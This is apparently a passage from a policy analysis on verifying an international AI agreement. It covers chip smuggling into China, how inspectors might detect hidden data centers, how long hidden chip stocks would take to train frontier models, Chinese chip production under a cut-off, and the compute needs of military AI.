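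American rules are hard to enforce partly because they rely on other countries' records. Malaysia's trade ministry said in June 2025 that servers with AI chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law (Fortune, 2025), so Malaysian officials had little reason of their own to track them. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exports of only $0.6 billion. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A shared registry would help because both countries would have to report each shipment and an auditor could compare the reports.

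### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI estimated the total smuggled into China in two ways. The first started with the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged by the end of 2025, which came to about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Allowing for false or exaggerated allegations, and assuming that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, raised this to about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the chips each probably sells, which gave about 700,000. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

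That range would be a serious problem for an agreement. Suppose China had 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents and declared only 290,000. Public evidence could not prove the declaration false, and the hidden 1.3 million would equal about three quarters of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI puts at 1.7 million. This is an extreme case, and American intelligence may know more than the public does. But it suggests that denying China chips has made a later agreement harder to verify, because inspectors could use the invoices from legal sales, while smugglers try to leave no records.

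### Looking for the buildings

If paperwork doesn't locate the chips, inspectors have to look for data centers directly. A large site needs a lot of power, and because AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, it also needs conspicuous cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of different sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What it could be mistaken for |
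|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very little, since few buildings so small have them |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | A hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | Almost any commercial building |

The 10,000-chip site would fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to about nine times that size have a cooling tower, so a cooling tower would make the site stand out in satellite images. The 100-chip site would fit into a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, software for detecting data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 MW and missed every smaller one, although the test included only four of those.

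Electricity records can also help locate a data center, because it draws roughly the same power day and night, while an office uses much less after dark. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and the United States has at least 137 such mines. An inspector would have to visit the site or find other evidence to tell these sites from a data center.

The number of candidates also rises quickly as the sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. If one team can inspect 50 sites a year, 27 teams could visit every site above 10 MW annually, but visiting every site above 0.1 MW might take 600. These figures cover only known data centers. A hidden one would be among millions of ordinary commercial buildings with similar electricity bills.

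Informants can reveal some of the sites that other methods miss. Someone has to sell the chips, wire the building and run the machines, and any of these people might talk to a journalist or a foreign government. But smaller sites employ fewer people, so this method, like the others, works less well on them.

This assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. A government that disguised its power supply and cooling could probably conceal a larger site. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They also admit that their 10 MW threshold rests on a single public study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

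The threshold will also become less useful as chips become more efficient, because buildings are detected by their power use and heat rather than by how much computing they do. Nvidia says its Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much computing per megawatt as the previous generation, Blackwell. If that holds for training, a 10 MW site full of Rubin chips would have the computing power of more than 50,000 H100s.

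### What a hidden stock could train

The time *T* that a training run takes depends on its size *F* in FLOP, the number of chips *n*, each chip's peak speed *s* and the share *u* of that speed that the chips reach in practice:

*T* = *F* / (*n* × *s* × *u*).

The largest known training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A run of that size would take 10,000 chips about 3.2 years (10<sup>8</sup> seconds) if each chip peaks at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second and averages half of that.

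The leading companies seldom publish the size of their runs, so any figure for 2026 is a guess. If the largest run has slightly more than tripled in size since 2025, as Belfield projected, it would be about 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The last row of the table shows the same model after a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, when developers can get the same abilities from a tenth of the computation.

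| Training run | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (2025) | 1,980 years | 32 years | 3.2 years | 4 months |
| 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP (guess for 2026) | 6,300 years | 101 years | 10 years | 1 year |
| 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (after a tenfold gain) | 630 years | 10 years | 1 year | 5 weeks |

The assumed speed is roughly that of an H100 using 16-bit numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a developer who could train the whole model that way would need about half the time.

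In the first two rows, a site small enough to escape notice takes years to match the frontier, which may have advanced by then. The 16 chips that the Scher draft would leave unmonitored are harmless on this measure. But a tenfold gain from better training methods would bring a 10,000-chip site within a year of the 2026 frontier. At the rate of progress Scher and colleagues cite, such a gain takes about two years. This strongly supports the draft's ban on research into such methods, though a government with a secret data center could presumably keep a few researchers hidden as well.

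Missing chips can also add up to more than any one hidden site. Epoch AI estimates that the 50,000 processors missing from Nvidia's count at Megaspeed are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. Anyone who had gathered them all in one place could have repeated the largest known training run of 2025 in about three and a half months.

Breaking the agreement is much easier than catching up with the frontier. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could reach the draft's maximum of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 23 days. The other side would probably never find out, though the resulting model would be far behind those already public.

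### Why a cut-off takes years to bite

A coal or oil embargo starts to hurt a country once its stocks run out, but chips that are already installed keep working as long as they have electricity and some spare parts, which a large country can supply itself.

There is no agreed figure for how long chips last. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that they last several years and assumes that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service. Companies often replace a chip long before it breaks because a newer one does the same work with less electricity. A country that could not buy newer chips would keep the old ones running. If 10% of the working chips failed each year, 73% of the original stock would still work after three years and 59% after five.

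Copying China's present stock of AI chips elsewhere would be expensive, but keeping it running would be fairly easy. At the end of 2025, China had about 1.12 million H100-equivalents that it had bought legally or made, plus perhaps 660,000 that smugglers had brought in. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will add about 880,000 in 2026. The total would then be nearly 2.7 million, not counting any foreign chips brought in during 2026. If China still has 10% of the world's computing power, the true figure could be closer to 5 million.

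A tenth of the lower figure would be enough to complete the 2026 training run in the table in about four and a half months. China would first have to bring enough chips together, since its sites are smaller than the biggest American ones. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Even so, a cut-off would probably come too late to stop the first big run after a breakout.

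### How many chips China can make

Forecasts of Chinese chip production differ mostly over which component will be scarce. Huawei has used up much of the stock it obtained from TSMC and now relies on the Chinese foundry SMIC for its processors. In 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would soon have enough capacity, because Huawei would need at most 20,000 wafers a month, less than half of a conservative estimate of SMIC's advanced output. However, Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that turning a wafer into a finished Huawei processor takes about eight months, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, so a decision to produce more would take most of a year to increase supply.

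High-bandwidth memory is the tighter limit. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, but about 430,000 of them will contain memory that Huawei stockpiled from Samsung or bought from smugglers in 2025. Another 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can make. Domestic high-bandwidth memory is enough for only about 240,000. Huawei's total output should provide just under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's, or 6% at most. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, that figure might stay at around 1% through 2028.

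The table gives a rough forecast, based on these estimates, of China's stock after a complete cut-off at the end of 2026. It starts from 2.7 million H100-equivalents and assumes that 10% of the chips fail each year. The middle row assumes that China produces 230,000 a year, or 1% of Nvidia's 2026 output.

| Chinese production per year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 million | 1.6 million |
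| 230,000 | 2.6 million | 2.5 million |
| 880,000, as in 2026 | 4.4 million | 5.2 million |

Even the middle row is nearly steady, so China could keep its current computing power for many years with only Chinese-made memory. The bottom row may be too optimistic for the first year or two, because Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will have used up its foreign memory by the end of 2026. It becomes more realistic later in the decade as Chinese memory makers expand.

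However, China would not keep up as the world's supply of chips grows. The best Huawei chip of 2026 has about half the computing power of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. SMIC can't buy EUV machines, and Chinese versions probably won't be ready before then. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as China could make, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

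The threat of a cut-off might therefore deter a government that expects the AI race to last ten years, but it would matter little to one that expects the race to be decided within two.

The figures in H100-equivalents also understate China's capacity to run trained models. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought almost 1.5 million of Nvidia's weakened H20 chips before April 2025. These count as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents because they do arithmetic slowly, but they move data so quickly that an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running a trained model.

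### What armies need the chips for

Most military AI consists of running finished models. An intelligence agency that wants to search captured documents, for example, can download an existing model rather than train a frontier one.

An army could run DeepSeek's V3 on sixteen H100s, which have enough memory to hold the model, and stay within the Scher draft's limit for unmonitored clusters. To read or write one token (a word or part of a word), a model performs about two operations for each parameter it uses. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, so a token takes about 7.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations. Even at only 10% of their 16-bit speed, the sixteen chips could process about 1.9 billion tokens a day, or some 1.4 billion words.

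| Military use | Computing needed | Would losing new chips restrain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising targets from a drone | A few chips to train, one small processor to run | Hardly |
| Translating and searching intercepted messages | An existing model on one or two servers | Hardly |
| Running 100,000 hacking agents at once | Thousands of chips, or tens of thousands for a larger model | Only if the army had to expand |
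| Training a better general model for planning or weapons research | Tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for months | Yes, after a few years |

The third row is the most difficult case for an agreement. Suppose each agent produces 50 tokens a second. With a model like V3, 100,000 agents would need about 3,700 H100s, far too few for satellites to find reliably. A model that used ten times as many parameters would need 37,000. Limits on training would keep these agents from getting much cleverer but would not restrict how many an army could run.

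Chinese military research may also work on a small scale. The American research group C4ADS (2026) searched six months of Chinese procurement records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. If all 56 chips were H100s and worked together for a year at half speed, they would perform about 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, slightly less than the Scher draft's maximum for a single run. This evidence is weak because public records would not show the armed forces' secret purchases, and C4ADS thinks it almost certainly missed many chips.

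Restricting chips will do less to prevent disinformation than any other danger BIS cited to justify its November rule, because disinformation is the easiest to produce with an existing model on a few servers. Designing new weapons could depend much more on the best models, but this varies by weapon. A laboratory can improve a drone's steering with very little computing, whereas an AI system that carried out years of weapons research on its own would probably need a frontier model and many chips to run it.

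Armies could keep every model that exists when an agreement begins, so each year that governments wait, more military work moves from the last row of the table into the rows above it, where a cut-off has little effect.
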